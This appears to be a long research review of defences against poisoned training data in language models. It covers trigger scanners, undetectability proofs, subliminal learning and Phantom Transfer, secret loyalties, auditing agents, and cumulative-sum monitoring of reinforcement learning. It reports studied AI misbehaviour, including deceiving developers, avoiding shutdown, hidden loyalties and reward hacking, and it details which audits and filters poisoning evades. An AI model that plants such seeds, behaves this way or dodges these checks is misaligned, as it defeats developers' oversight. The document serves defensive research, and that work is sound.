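### The problem with base models

Ideally, a developer would find a backdoor right after pretraining, before paying for later stages. The Microsoft scanner is poorly suited to this. Bullwinkel and colleagues planted all their backdoors through SFT and tested no base models. A base model that has not trained on chats will not have learned to associate chat markers with poisoned text, so prompting it with those markers may extract nothing useful.

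One of their models did output its trigger when prompted with only the marker that starts any text, which a base model would recognise. But that model had been fine-tuned on poisoned examples. If a base model produced documents in the same proportions as its pretraining data, with 250 poisoned documents in a billion, the chance of at least one poisoned document in 510 outputs would be about 0.013%.

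The last step of the scan is also less reliable on a base model, because the behaviour may be too weak to notice. Before SFT, Hu and colleagues' largest model ran the planted command in only 3.8% of attempts, so the scanner could test the correct trigger and detect no clear change.

Whether a trigger works in a checkpoint depends on the behaviour it is meant to cause. The Gaperon triggers can switch the language of a plain text continuation up to 99% of the time, which does not require the model to follow instructions. Apertus, another model family, had a trigger for German answers in its pretraining data, but Antoun and colleagues found no reliable response to it in early tests. They suspect that the 50 conversations the developers used, repeated twice, were too few.

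A developer could fine-tune a copy of the base model on a small set of trusted conversations, scan the copy, and then discard it. This is an inference from Hu and colleagues' results, and none of these scanner studies tests it. The extra training could make a planted behaviour strong enough to detect, and would take little compute compared with pretraining.

Fine-tuning would probably not fix the extraction step, though. The copy would have been trained on chat markers only in clean conversations, so prompting it with the markers would tend to reproduce those conversations instead of the poisoned pretraining text. The developer would need candidate triggers from elsewhere, such as unusual strings that a filter found in the corpus. A clean result would also apply only to behaviours that this fine-tuning brought out.

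Comparing the copy's weights with the base model's shows only the clean fine-tuning, because the backdoor is already in both. Khilar's method would need a trusted checkpoint from before the poison entered, and a model pretrained on poisoned text from the start has no such checkpoint. Activation matching is more promising because its clean model can come from another family, but that model must not have trained on the same poisoned web pages.

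### What the undetectability theorem proves

A well-known theorem can be misread as proof that scanning is hopeless. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) considers a malicious company that trains a classifier for a client and keeps a secret key. The key lets the company flip the classifier's answer on any input by changing the input slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the classifier from one that an honest company trained. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem.

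The theorem has two main versions. One applies to any classifier but assumes the defender can only submit inputs and read the outputs. It relies on digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Such signatures exist if some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Without the key, no efficient search can find an input on which the original and backdoored classifiers differ. A defender who examines the weights might still notice the part of the classifier that checks signatures.

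Goldwasser and colleagues prove the stronger version, in which the defender can see all the weights and the training data, only for two types of network with one hidden layer and random first-layer weights. The attacker follows the normal training algorithm but secretly chooses the random numbers for that layer. For one type of network, the proof assumes that certain lattice problems, which also underlie some modern encryption, are hard to solve. For the other, it assumes that nobody can efficiently find a particular kind of faint pattern in random data.

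*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends this to a large class of deeper networks. The honest and backdoored models have almost the same probability distribution, so even someone with unlimited computing power could not reliably tell them apart. The backdoor lets its owner find very different inputs that the network treats as unusually similar, which is different from a phrase that triggers a chosen behaviour.

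In all these constructions, the attacker controls the training process or the weights, which is a serious concern for anyone who downloads a checkpoint from an untrusted publisher. Someone who can only place text on the web has much less control, because the developer chooses the random numbers and runs the training. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that data poisoning would probably be detectable, citing the spectral method of Tran and colleagues. That is weak reassurance for web-scale pretraining, where the method needs an implausibly large separation between poisoned and clean text.

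Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues more directly that a defender could learn the trigger rule if the model learns it only from labels showing whether the planted behaviour should appear in each training example. If the attack works, training on those examples has taught the model to tell triggers from other inputs. A defender with the same number of labelled examples could run the same training and learn the same rule. If the rule were too hard to learn from examples, the attacker's own training would fail too.

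Experiments on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters followed this pattern. When the rule depended on one secret position in a list of 16 numbers, the backdoored models distinguished triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models did so with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule depended on all 16 positions in a complicated way, both sets of models did no better than guessing.

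The proof does not cover attackers who edit the weights or tailor the training inputs to the secret rule. It also concerns learning the rule from examples of the trigger, which a defender with a suspicious checkpoint usually does not have.

Kaneko tested whether an existing search method could supply those examples, starting from the model and the known planted output. Each trigger consisted of one to ten strings that all had to appear together. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. With ten, most attempts failed to reach 95% accuracy even with 10,000 examples.

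## Tendencies with no trigger

An untriggered tendency can appear in any response, so even a perfect trigger scanner would find no trigger string. Whether the defender can find the responsible training text depends on whether the seed is diffuse. A seed can be untriggered, diffuse, or both.

| | Individual texts reveal the seed | Texts look ordinary one by one |
|---|---|---|
| Has a trigger | Hu and colleagues' false rule about a command | Draganov and colleagues' preference for a religion, which appears when a prompt mentions a certain politician |
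| Has no trigger | Lai and colleagues' habit of calling a server | Draganov and colleagues' constant preference for a country, religion or politician |

With a diffuse seed, there may be no document worth deleting. Suppose a planted preference shifts some feature of a text, such as how often the writer picks one synonym over another, by 0.05 standard deviations. If half the texts were poisoned, a detector that judged each text by this feature would be right about 51% of the time. But across 10,000 poisoned texts, the average shift would be five times the standard error, which is very unlikely to be chance.

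Training can pick up the signal in a similar way. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that a trait can change a model's output in ways that people struggle to see but another model learns from many samples. A defender can add up the signal too, but needs to know which feature to measure and to have clean text very similar to the suspect text, because a slight difference in subject matter could shift the average by more than the poison does.

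### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that one model can pass a preference to another through text that never mentions it, which they called subliminal learning. *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes one of the original tests, in which a "teacher" model instructed to love owls wrote sequences of numbers. A "student" copy of the same model, trained on those numbers, then chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Teachers with broadly harmful tendencies also passed those on.

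Gisler and colleagues tested whether ordinary sentences could do the same when their meaning was fixed. They told a teacher model, a copy of OpenAI's small GPT-4.1 nano, to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals. Another model rejected paraphrases that changed the meaning, and a keyword filter removed any hints of the animal. The researchers trained one student on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases and another on paraphrases from a teacher with no such instruction. When the teacher was told to love dolphins, the first student chose them 19.1 points more often than the second. The gap was 11.1 points for eagles and between 2 and 4 points for elephants, wolves and owls, though the owl result was not statistically significant.

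The preference spread just as well through sentences that insulted the animal. Training on paraphrases of claims such as "dolphins are vicious bullies" made the student 18.1 points more likely to choose dolphins, and the equivalent figure for eagles was 12.8. Someone who read all of this training text would expect it to have the opposite effect, if any.

There is a partial mathematical explanation for cases where teacher and student start from the same weights. Let Δ be the change in the teacher's weights when it acquired the trait. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, shows that when the student trains to match the teacher's outputs, its first update *d* is approximately:

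d ≈ E[JᵀJ] Δ, so d · Δ ≈ E[‖JΔ‖²] ≥ 0

The matrix J describes how the outputs change when each weight changes slightly, and E is an average over the training inputs. An average of squares cannot be negative, so the update moves the student towards the teacher or at right angles to that direction, whatever the text is about. The argument assumes that the changes are small and that the teacher's weights have changed, so it does not strictly cover Gisler and colleagues' teachers, whose only change was an instruction in their prompt.

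Developers might be able to use the same quantities in a test before training. Madl calculated the angle between *d* and Δ in a small image classifier and found that it predicted very accurately how much of the teacher's ability the student would pick up. The test did not work in language models, where Madl found no reliable way to predict before training whether any of the naturally occurring traits studied would transfer.

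Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect is fragile. LoRA fine-tunes a model with less computation by training a small add-on to the weights instead of the weights themselves. In their tests on two small open models, the effect depended on the size of the add-on and disappeared when they trained all the weights. If this holds generally, number sequences pose less risk to developers who train all the weights. Gisler and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI does not disclose its method, so it is unclear whether the objection applies to their results.

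The effect also depended on context. Nief and colleagues trained one student with a system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes each conversation) stating that the model was ChatGPT. With that prompt, the student named wolves as its favourite animal in 97.9% of responses. With no system prompt, it did so in 13.0%, close to the original model's 8.9%. An auditor who tests the student without the system prompt used in training could therefore miss a very strong preference.

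A defender can also examine the dataset as a whole. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) presents a method, SALVE, that searches for the instruction *s* that would make a model most likely to produce the dataset:

maximise Σ log p(y_i | x_i, s)

Here x_i is a prompt and y_i is its answer in the dataset. The resulting instruction approximates the teacher's, even if no single answer looks odd. The method suits a fine-tuning set that one model wrote under one instruction. A web crawl has millions of authors, and a single instruction that fits all of them would probably reveal little about a small planted part of the data.

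### Phantom Transfer

The effect Cloud and colleagues found largely disappeared when teacher and student were different models, which would protect a developer whose model an outsider could not copy. Draganov and colleagues' Phantom Transfer attack removed this protection. It used short, ordinary-looking answers to general requests, and training on answers from Google's Gemma-3 also changed the preferences of OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

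Draganov and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma-3 and OLMo-2 as their main student models. They planted preferences for Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Joseph Stalin or the United Kingdom, then asked 50 versions of a question about the model's favourite religion, leader or country. Students often named the target after training on poisoned data, but almost never after training on clean data. The effect also appeared in three more model families, though its strength varied unpredictably. One model named Reagan in 96% of answers but Catholicism in 12%.

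The researchers tried 11 data-level defences, including the word-frequency filters, language-model judges and clustering methods discussed earlier. Some had unrealistic advantages. One judge, for example, was given the target and an exact description of how the attack worked. The word-frequency filters caught 4.1% to 5.4% of poisoned examples, and the judges caught 0.1% to 5.8%. On clean data, the basic word filter flagged 3.6% of examples and the basic judge 7.8%, so neither could usefully separate poisoned from clean examples. However, both caught every poisoned example in a standard backdoor dataset.

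The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named the target under four of the defences. The control was removing 10% of examples at random.

| Target | Random removal | Fully informed judge | Paraphrasing every answer | Classifier trained on this poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% | 34% |
| Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% | 56% |
| Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% | 0% |
| United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% | 36% |

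The classifier completely blocked the preference for Stalin, but it was trained on examples of the same four attacks, which a real defender would not have. Paraphrasing more than halved three of the preferences. The apparent rise for the United Kingdom could be chance, since each figure is based on only about 50 answers. On the larger GPT-4.1, paraphrasing cut the Stalin preference from 33% to 8% but reduced the others much less.

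The experiment may understate how well the defences would work in practice. The researchers had already discarded examples with visible signs of the preference, so a low detection rate is partly a result of that filtering. Their main datasets were also entirely poisoned, which probably left the clustering methods no clean majority to compare against. A filter might do better on a mixed dataset, but nothing in the results suggests that examining one example at a time would be enough.

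### Share or count?

Phantom Transfer's success depended on the share of training examples that were poisoned, whereas Souly and colleagues found that planting a fixed trigger depended on the number of poisoned documents. On Gemma-3, poisoning 40% of the examples worked about as well in a dataset of 5,000 as in one of 10,000.

If pretraining followed the same rule, planting such a preference through the open web would be close to impossible. K2-Horizon was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens, so a 40% share is about 6 trillion, and even 1% is 151 billion. A small fine-tuning set is far more vulnerable, because a single contractor could supply 2,000 examples, which is 40% of a set of 5,000.

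However, this is weak evidence about pretraining. The comparison used one model, one target and two dataset sizes that differed by a factor of two, whereas Souly and colleagues varied the poisoned share by a factor of more than 20. The experiments also differed in the stage of training and the behaviour planted, so the lack of a trigger may not explain why their results differed. Draganov and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning. Nobody knows whether such a preference, if planted during pretraining, would survive in the finished assistant, or whether reinforcement learning would amplify it.

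A share rule would also not protect a developer who has one model rewrite the whole corpus. Every document would carry whatever that model adds, and the poisoned share could approach 100% without an attacker placing any text on the web. Gisler and colleagues suggest testing the generating model directly for unwanted traits, in addition to keeping provenance records. A developer can run these tests before generating any data, and they take much less work than checking billions of rewritten pages.

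### Ordinary text about AI

Text can also shift a model's dispositions by openly describing how AI systems behave. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each. They removed most text about AI from one corpus and left the other three unfiltered. They added synthetic articles, stories and papers, about 1% of the total, to two of the unfiltered corpora. In these texts, AI systems behaved either badly or well.

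They then presented each base model with situations in which an AI assistant had to choose between two actions, one of which was something like deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions but not the second.

| Pretraining text | Bad choices, covered situations | Bad choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
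| Unfiltered, plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect that carried over to new situations, while the bad examples had a small effect that did not carry over, perhaps because the unfiltered web already contains plenty of stories about dangerous AI. After SFT and preference training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples made bad choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. The model trained on bad examples also ended up better behaved than the unfiltered one. When Tice and colleagues added the synthetic text only near the end of base-model training, however, the bad examples did have a lasting effect. Mid-training data therefore deserves closer checks than its small size suggests.

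A seed of this kind would have no trigger, and a reader would have little reason to reject any one science-fiction story. It would be easier to filter than Phantom Transfer because the documents share a subject. But Tice and colleagues could write their blocklist only because they knew what to look for, and it flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data. A seed about a product or a political party would need a different blocklist.

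The experiment does not show that an outsider could do this covertly. One percent of the corpus was about 5.5 billion tokens, and Tice and colleagues leave open whether a larger model would need the same number of tokens or the same percentage of its corpus. They trained each model once, measured the models' choices between two written options instead of their actions, and did not test reinforcement learning.

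### Comparing a model with its baseline

If the training text shows no sign of a planted disposition, the defender has to examine the model. The simplest approach is to ask it many questions and compare its answers with those of a clean model. Draganov and colleagues did this with a version of Gemma-3 that favoured Reagan. They asked it direct questions, such as what its favourite thing was, and had GPT-5 judge whether anything was abnormal. GPT-5 flagged the poisoned model in 100% of evaluations and a clean model in 30%.

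The gap is wide enough that a few questions would separate the two models. If flags on the clean model were independent, five in a row would occur only about 0.2% of the time. But a defender with no clean model for comparison would not know that a 30% flag rate was normal, and might mistake a clean model for a compromised one. The planted preference was also very strong, whereas a tendency that appears in one answer out of 500 would barely change the flag rate.

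Petri is an automated auditor in which one language model converses with the model being tested and another scores the transcripts. It barely distinguished the poisoned model from the clean one. Forcing the model to continue a sentence such as "My loyalty is to" gave mixed results. Direct questioning and forced continuations both worked much worse on the version with a trigger.

A model's preferences can also shift without poisoned data. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that fine-tuning on data from a model with no planted preference still changed how often the student named particular animals. The size of the change was strongly related to how often the student had named that animal before. In Gisler and colleagues' experiment, harmless paraphrases raised the preference for dolphins from 31.8% to 34.4%, a change that could be chance. They attribute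 a rise of the same size, 2.6 points, to a teacher with a preference for elephants. A rule that flagged any rise of 2.5 points or more would catch the elephant preference but also falsely flag the dolphin one.

The defender therefore needs a second comparison model, given the same kind of training on clean data. Testing many traits also requires more evidence for each. At the usual 5% significance level, 1,000 tests on a clean model would produce about 50 false alarms. To keep the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, each test would have to meet a threshold of 0.005%. Distinguishing a rate of 0.2% from a normal 0.1% would then take about 72,000 responses from each model, three times as many as for a single suspected trait.

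### Auditing agents

An auditor can have a language model investigate another model and suggest what is wrong with it, instead of working through a fixed list. Sheshadri and colleagues tested this on their AuditBench models, whose 14 hidden behaviours included excessive flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone.

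With the most useful tool, a helper model wrote many varied openings, and the suspect model continued them as plain text outside its usual chat format. This raised the success rate to 58.0%. When the investigator instead received summaries of Petri transcripts, the rate fell slightly below the baseline, to 30.9%, but the investigator found different behaviours. For example, it identified undue deference to users in 41 of 64 runs with the summaries and 17 without them.

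These averages combine very different results across models. The best tool succeeded in up to 86.6% of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. It helped much less on models that had learned from demonstrations, especially those trained more strongly not to confess. The investigator most reliably found behaviours such as flattery, which show up in ordinary conversation. AuditBench provides little evidence about a tendency that appears in 0.2% of responses.

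Wrong guesses also don't affect the score. An investigator that must name ten behaviours will name ten even for a clean model, and someone would have to check them all.

### Looking inside the model

A weak tendency may show in a model's internal activity before it affects many answers. One way to look for it is with a persona vector, a direction in that activity that corresponds to a character trait. The defender computes it by subtracting the average activity during neutral responses from the average during responses that show the trait:

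v = mean(h | trait) − mean(h | neutral)

They then measure how far the suspect model's average activity has moved along *v* since an earlier checkpoint. This requires no trigger, but the defender has to name a trait and have examples of it, and needs a separate vector for each suspected trait. A large shift could also come from harmless training that made the model warmer or more formal.

Auditors can also add such a vector to a model's internal activity and watch what changes. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave their investigator a vector meant to make the audited model more honest, the investigator's success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%. Another vector, derived from prompts that draw out confessions, worked better than ordinary conversation on eight of the 14 behaviours. Overall, tools that read or changed internal activity helped mainly with models that were already easier to audit.

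Model diffing, which compares two checkpoints, doesn't require a named trait. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) lists methods that compare weights, internal activity on ordinary text, or next-token probabilities. *Diff Mining* (2026) takes the last approach, looking for tokens that fine-tuning made more likely. On models with planted biases, a single pass found tokens related to about a third of the biases. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compares written outputs instead. The two methods it tested both correctly reported that one model's answers had become shorter and less detailed, but neither detected that the model assumed its user was a woman.

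Diffing needs a checkpoint from before the tendency appeared, and there may be none if the tendency was planted in pretraining text. The activation matching of Haselhorst and colleagues has a further problem, because an untriggered tendency is part of the suspect model's ordinary activity. The clean copy would probably learn it too, leaving no difference to detect.

Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, use the fact that such a tendency is always present. Suppose one suspected teacher has written several datasets on different tasks. The defender fine-tunes a separate copy of the same base model on each and records how the weights change. A trait that the teacher adds to everything should change the weights similarly every time, while the skills needed for each task should vary. The method, STIFLE, estimates the trait's direction from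 the average change Δ̄ and the matrix S, which describes how the changes vary between datasets:

û = S⁻¹Δ̄ / ‖S⁻¹Δ̄‖

In effect, this divides the average change in each direction by its variance. Suppose the trait moves the weights by 1 unit on average with a variance of 0.01, and a useful skill moves them by 5 units with a variance of 4. The average change points mostly towards the skill. After division, the trait's component is 100 and the skill's is 1.25, so the result points almost entirely towards the trait.

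The defender can find out what the direction means by amplifying it and reading the model's answers. Egan and colleagues planted animal preferences in a model with 7 billion parameters, using ten different tasks. When they amplified the direction enough, the model began mentioning the animal in reply to questions such as what the capital of France is, so a defender would not have needed to suspect animals beforehand.

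The formula always returns a direction, even if the teacher has no hidden trait, so someone has to judge whether the exaggerated model shows a disposition or just a common writing style. The tests used only LoRA, the form of training in which subliminal learning is most common. The method also suits developers who train on one model's output much better than those who train on web text, which has no single teacher.

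Madl's results are a reason not to rely on any one of these checks. In one experiment, a student learned a preference for a named organisation even though the researchers had excluded the name from what it was trained to predict. A scan for unusually likely tokens in the finished model could detect the preference. In another experiment, a student acquired about 63% of its teacher's tendency to agree with users' false claims, and four different audits missed it. A defender using only the token scan would probably have cleared this second model by mistake.

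### Secret loyalties

A secret loyalty could be untriggered in a stronger sense than a fondness for owls. The essay *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* considers a model that continuously pursues its beneficiary's interests and decides when acting is worth the risk. No fixed input leads to a fixed output in such a model, so a method that searches for that link may find nothing.

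Existing audits did poorly even on a much simpler loyalty. Lamerton and Roger gave auditors increasing amounts of information about models that encouraged extreme acts in favour of one politician. Five questioning techniques detected nothing when the auditor knew only that a secret loyalty might exist, or when the auditor also knew what kind of conversation activated it. When the auditor knew the politician's name, the best technique succeeded in 5 of 30 responses (17%), and Petri still could not distinguish the loyal models from clean ones.

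A trigger can be almost any string, but a loyalty has to benefit someone, and only a limited number of governments, companies and powerful individuals could plausibly plant one and gain from it. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* calls this limit a "tractable defensive foothold". A defender can list likely beneficiaries and test whether the model treats one of them differently from comparable entities.

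Lamerton and Roger's results support this, but only when the auditor knew both the politician and the kind of conversation that activated the loyalty. The loyal behaviour then appeared in 18% of responses about that politician and 4% to 8% of those about four others. When the auditor knew only the name, Petri found no meaningful difference between the politicians. To find a loyalty that depends on circumstances, the defender has to search combinations of beneficiary and circumstance. Testing 50 beneficiaries in 20 kinds of situation, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 20,000 conversations. A large developer could afford that, but the list of situations could still omit the right one.

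The comparison with other beneficiaries is essential because clean models can look loyal. In the Petri audits where the auditor had the most information, human reviewers saw loyal-looking behaviour in 70% of conversations with a clean 1.5-billion-parameter model and 40% of those with its loyal counterpart. The prompts were so leading that the clean model often went along with them.

*How Secret Loyalty Differs* also argues that a general goal should take more training data to plant than a simple reflex, giving filters more chances to catch it. Lamerton and Roger's models needed about 60,000 examples to become loyal in 70% of the relevant conversations, while a fixed trigger worked every time after fewer than 1,000. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated samples of 100 conversations from the training data. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of its seven most serious flags were correct, and when 3.125%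 was poisoned, one of three was correct. It wrongly flagged two clean conversations in each sample, a false positive rate of about 2%. That rate is manageable for a fine-tuning set, but it would produce about 20 million false positives in a billion web documents.

Those conversations openly encouraged extreme acts, which made them relatively easy to flag. Phantom Transfer shows that data can plant a preference for a politician without any such content. But nobody has shown that innocuous-looking text can teach a model to judge when to act on that politician's behalf, which is very different from naming a favourite.

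## Monitoring behaviour while reinforcement learning runs

A tendency too weak to find in a checkpoint becomes easier to detect as reinforcement learning strengthens it. The habit that Lai and colleagues planted became so common during the run that simply counting its occurrences would eventually have revealed it. The defender wants to detect such a habit early, before it does much damage.

There is also much less text to search than in pretraining. Lai and colleagues limited Qwen3-8B's responses to 640 tokens. With that limit, the 38,400 rollouts of a 600-step run contain at most about 25 million tokens, while pretraining a large model takes trillions. Commercial reinforcement learning runs are far larger, but the developer generates every rollout and can log all of them.

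### What to record

Tool calls and network destinations are the easiest to record because the training software already handles them. In Lai and colleagues' setup, the software searched each response for a tool call, ran the command and returned the output to the model. A log of those commands would have contained every call to the outside server. Any call was suspicious because the prompts offered no tools. But an agent learning to browse the web may have good reason to contact thousands of addresses, so its developer would need a list of the expected ones.

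**Counting recurring phrases** can reveal a slogan, a brand name or a verbal tic. A program counts short word sequences in each batch of rollouts and compares the counts with those from the starting checkpoint. It will miss a tendency that the model expresses in different words each time.

**Behaviour on fixed held-out prompts** is useful to monitor because a change in the training questions cannot explain a change in the answers. The tests need to be frequent. In the version of Lai and colleagues' experiment with a trigger, Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed near its starting rate for about 50 steps, then reached about 73% on triggered prompts by step 100. A developer who tested every 50 steps could have seen an unremarkable result in one test and 73% in the next.

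**Average advantage** shows which features the training is currently rewarding. For a feature *f*, such as a web address or a phrase, the defender compares rollouts that contain it with rollouts that don't:

G(f) = mean(A | f) − mean(A | no f)

A positive gap means training is pushing the feature up. The defender can also record the model's internal activity, which is harder to interpret than any of these counts.

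### A cumulative-sum alarm

The obvious way to monitor a feature is to raise an alarm when one step contains too many instances of it. If the feature normally appears in 0.2% of rollouts, a step with 64 rollouts contains 0.13 instances on average. An alarm set at two instances would still go off by chance in four or five steps of a 600-step run.

A cumulative sum adds up small excesses over many steps instead:

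S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − k)

Here *x_t* is the number of rollouts at step *t* that contain the feature, and *k* is an allowance slightly above the normal number. The alarm goes off when *S* reaches a threshold *h*. *S* never falls below zero, so a long quiet period cannot cancel out a later rise.

Suppose the normal rate is 0.2% and the defender wants to catch a rise to 2%. Those rates correspond to 0.128 and 1.28 instances per step, and a standard formula puts the allowance between them:

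k = (1.28 − 0.128) / ln(1.28 / 0.128) = 0.5

With *h* at 5, the chance of a false alarm in 600 steps is about 0.14% if instances occur independently. Raising *h* by 1 makes false alarms about ten times rarer.

Lai and colleagues report call rates every 16 steps for one Qwen run, which used a stronger seed than their main experiment and started at a call rate of about 2%. The rates match whole numbers of calls in 64 rollouts. The table starts the running sum at step 32 and updates it only at the steps listed.

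| Step | Rollouts that called the server | Calls in 64 rollouts | Accuracy on training questions | Sum S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 6.2% | 4 | 51.6% | 3.5 |
| 48 | 15.6% | 10 | 46.9% | 13.0 |
| 64 | 28.1% | 18 | 57.8% | 30.5 |
| 80 | 53.1% | 34 | 79.7% | 64.0 |

The alarm went off at step 48. Accuracy was then 46.9%, barely above the initial 44%, so a developer watching only the scores would have noticed nothing unusual. An alarm that updated at every step would have gone off by about step 33, because two steps with four calls each are enough to trigger it.

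In the main Qwen experiment, the call rate was zero for 144 steps and near 100% by step 300. If it had risen in a straight line, the alarm would have gone off at step 150, after about nine calls, with roughly 4% of rollouts calling the server. Lai and colleagues place the start of the climb nearer step 160, so the alarm would have gone off later, but probably at a call rate not much higher than 4%.

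### Counting thousands of features

These examples assume that the defender was already counting calls to the server. A defender who doesn't know what someone planted has to count many things, which produces more false alarms. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per feature, monitoring 100,000 features produces about 100 false alarms per run, so one planted habit would be one flag among about 101.

*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a system on this scale. It passes each transcript through a separate language model and a sparse autoencoder with about 262,000 features, then looks for features that change during training, so nobody has to list suspicious phrases beforehand. But at the same 0.1% false-alarm rate, it would wrongly flag about 262 features.

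A stricter threshold removes most of these false alarms and delays detection only slightly. Raising *h* from 5 to 8.5 cuts the expected number of false alarms among 100,000 features from about 140 to less than 0.05. In the straight-line example, the alarm would go off at step 152 instead of step 150. These figures are optimistic because they are based on every feature having a steady normal rate of 0.2%. Real rates vary with the prompts, and a batch with many database questions will contain more database commands. Comparing rollouts only with others for similar prompts removes some of that variation.

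False alarms caused by chance are therefore easier to deal with than those caused by ordinary training. Reinforcement learning is supposed to change the model, so many features will rise because the model is learning what its developer wants, and a stricter threshold won't remove the alarms they set off.

### Growth that the developer wanted

Intended learning can appear as suddenly as a planted habit. Zhao and colleagues' models quickly converged on a single answer format, although nobody had planted a preference for it. A curve that climbs from zero to 100% in 150 steps could mean that the model has learned to check its arithmetic or to forward questions to an unknown third party, and accuracy rises in both cases.

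The defender has to investigate what each growing feature does, starting with those that the task doesn't need or that affect something outside the conversation. Running the same reinforcement learning on a trusted checkpoint would also help. Lai and colleagues' unpoisoned copy of Qwen never called the server, so in their case the comparison would have shown that the calls came from the poisoning. However, the second run roughly doubles the compute required, and a developer whose pretraining data was poisoned has no clean checkpoint to use.

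An easier test is to repeat some rollouts with network access switched off. If accuracy falls sharply, the model was getting answers over the network. This test can detect reliance on a server but not a planted opinion, which the model can express without network access.

### Reading the rollouts

Another model could read the rollouts and flag suspicious ones. Lai and colleagues tried this with Llama Guard 3, Meta's classifier for harmful content, on 409 rollouts from a Haiku run. It flagged 13 (3.2%), none of which had called the server. This is unsurprising, since forwarding a mathematics question is neither toxic nor violent.

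Lai and colleagues then had Claude Haiku act as a general auditor on a 1% sample and revised its instructions several times. With the best version, one of 22 flags was correct. They suggest that a reviewer looking specifically for unusual tool calls would probably have done better. But in their final instructions, they had already told the auditor to flag web requests to outside addresses that were not part of the task, which is almost exactly the planted habit.

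It is unclear how many calls the auditor missed. Nearly every rollout was eventually calling the server, so if the sample was spread evenly over the run, the auditor missed almost all of the calls in it. If most of the sample came from before the rate of calls climbed, the one call it correctly flagged may have been the only one. In either case, a program that searched for the commands would have used less compute and been more reliable.

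Part of the weakness may come from judging each rollout alone. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) compares monitors that do this with agents that can search the whole log. Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on instruction-following tasks and medical questions. One judge scored the quality of each answer, and a second introduced a known flaw by adding a bonus whenever the answer contained a chosen feature, such as particular words, a blessing, self-praise or a fixed layout.

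The feature took over in six of eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. Monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six takeovers, and giving them the scores didn't help. The researchers' own agent compared early responses with late ones, formed a hypothesis about what had changed, and wrote programs to test it. It found all six takeovers, and the best version's estimates of when they began were off by 20 steps on average. General-purpose coding agents also found all six, but their estimates of the start were sometimes far off. One estimated step 158 for a takeover that began around step 460.

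Unlike a live monitor, the agents could read the finished log. Dating the start of self-praise is much easier after seeing hundreds of later answers full of it. The comparison also covered only runs in which a takeover had occurred, so it gives no false-alarm rate for ordinary training. Still, a developer could run such an agent on the log so far every 50 steps to look for habits that nobody had thought to count.

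### Does a reward advantage give early warning?

Lai and colleagues report that in the Qwen run, the advantage gap opened about 80 steps before the call rate began to climb. The average advantage of rollouts with server calls peaked near 0.9 around step 175. The gap narrowed after step 200, when most responses in each group included calls and had fewer alternatives to outscore. A developer who began checking late in the run could therefore have found only a small gap, even though the habit was already widespread.

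That timing conflicts with the reported call rate, so it is weak evidence of how much warning a defender would get. In any case, a simple counter would have registered the first call by the time the gap appeared. The gap can add a forecast of which rare features are about to grow.

The forecast needs a certain number of instances. Within a group whose rewards differ, GRPO scales the advantages to have a standard deviation of 1, so the average over *m* calls has a standard error of about 1/√m. To detect an advantage of 0.9 with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the defender needs

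m ≈ (3.09 / 0.9)² ≈ 12

calls. At a rate of 0.2% and 64 rollouts per step, 12 calls take about 94 steps, which would still be in time for a climb that began at step 160. Haiku's settings suggest 512 rollouts per step. Twelve calls would then take about 12 steps, well before its climb began around step 40. If the true starting rate was much lower than 0.2%, as the long run of zeros suggests for Qwen, the forecast would come later.

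Runs by Wang and colleagues offer some independent support. During the first 60 steps, they measured how strongly each feature was associated with good answers, before any bonus. Three features were about equally common in good and bad answers, with odds ratios between 0.91 and 1.09, and all three had begun to take over by step 116. The two features with the lowest odds ratios, 0.53 and 0.57, began to take over only after step 450.

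Six runs are too few to establish a rule. The low-scoring features did eventually take over because the bonus kept rewarding them, so a defender should calculate the gap from the reward used in training, not from a separate measure of quality, which could make a dangerous feature look harmless.

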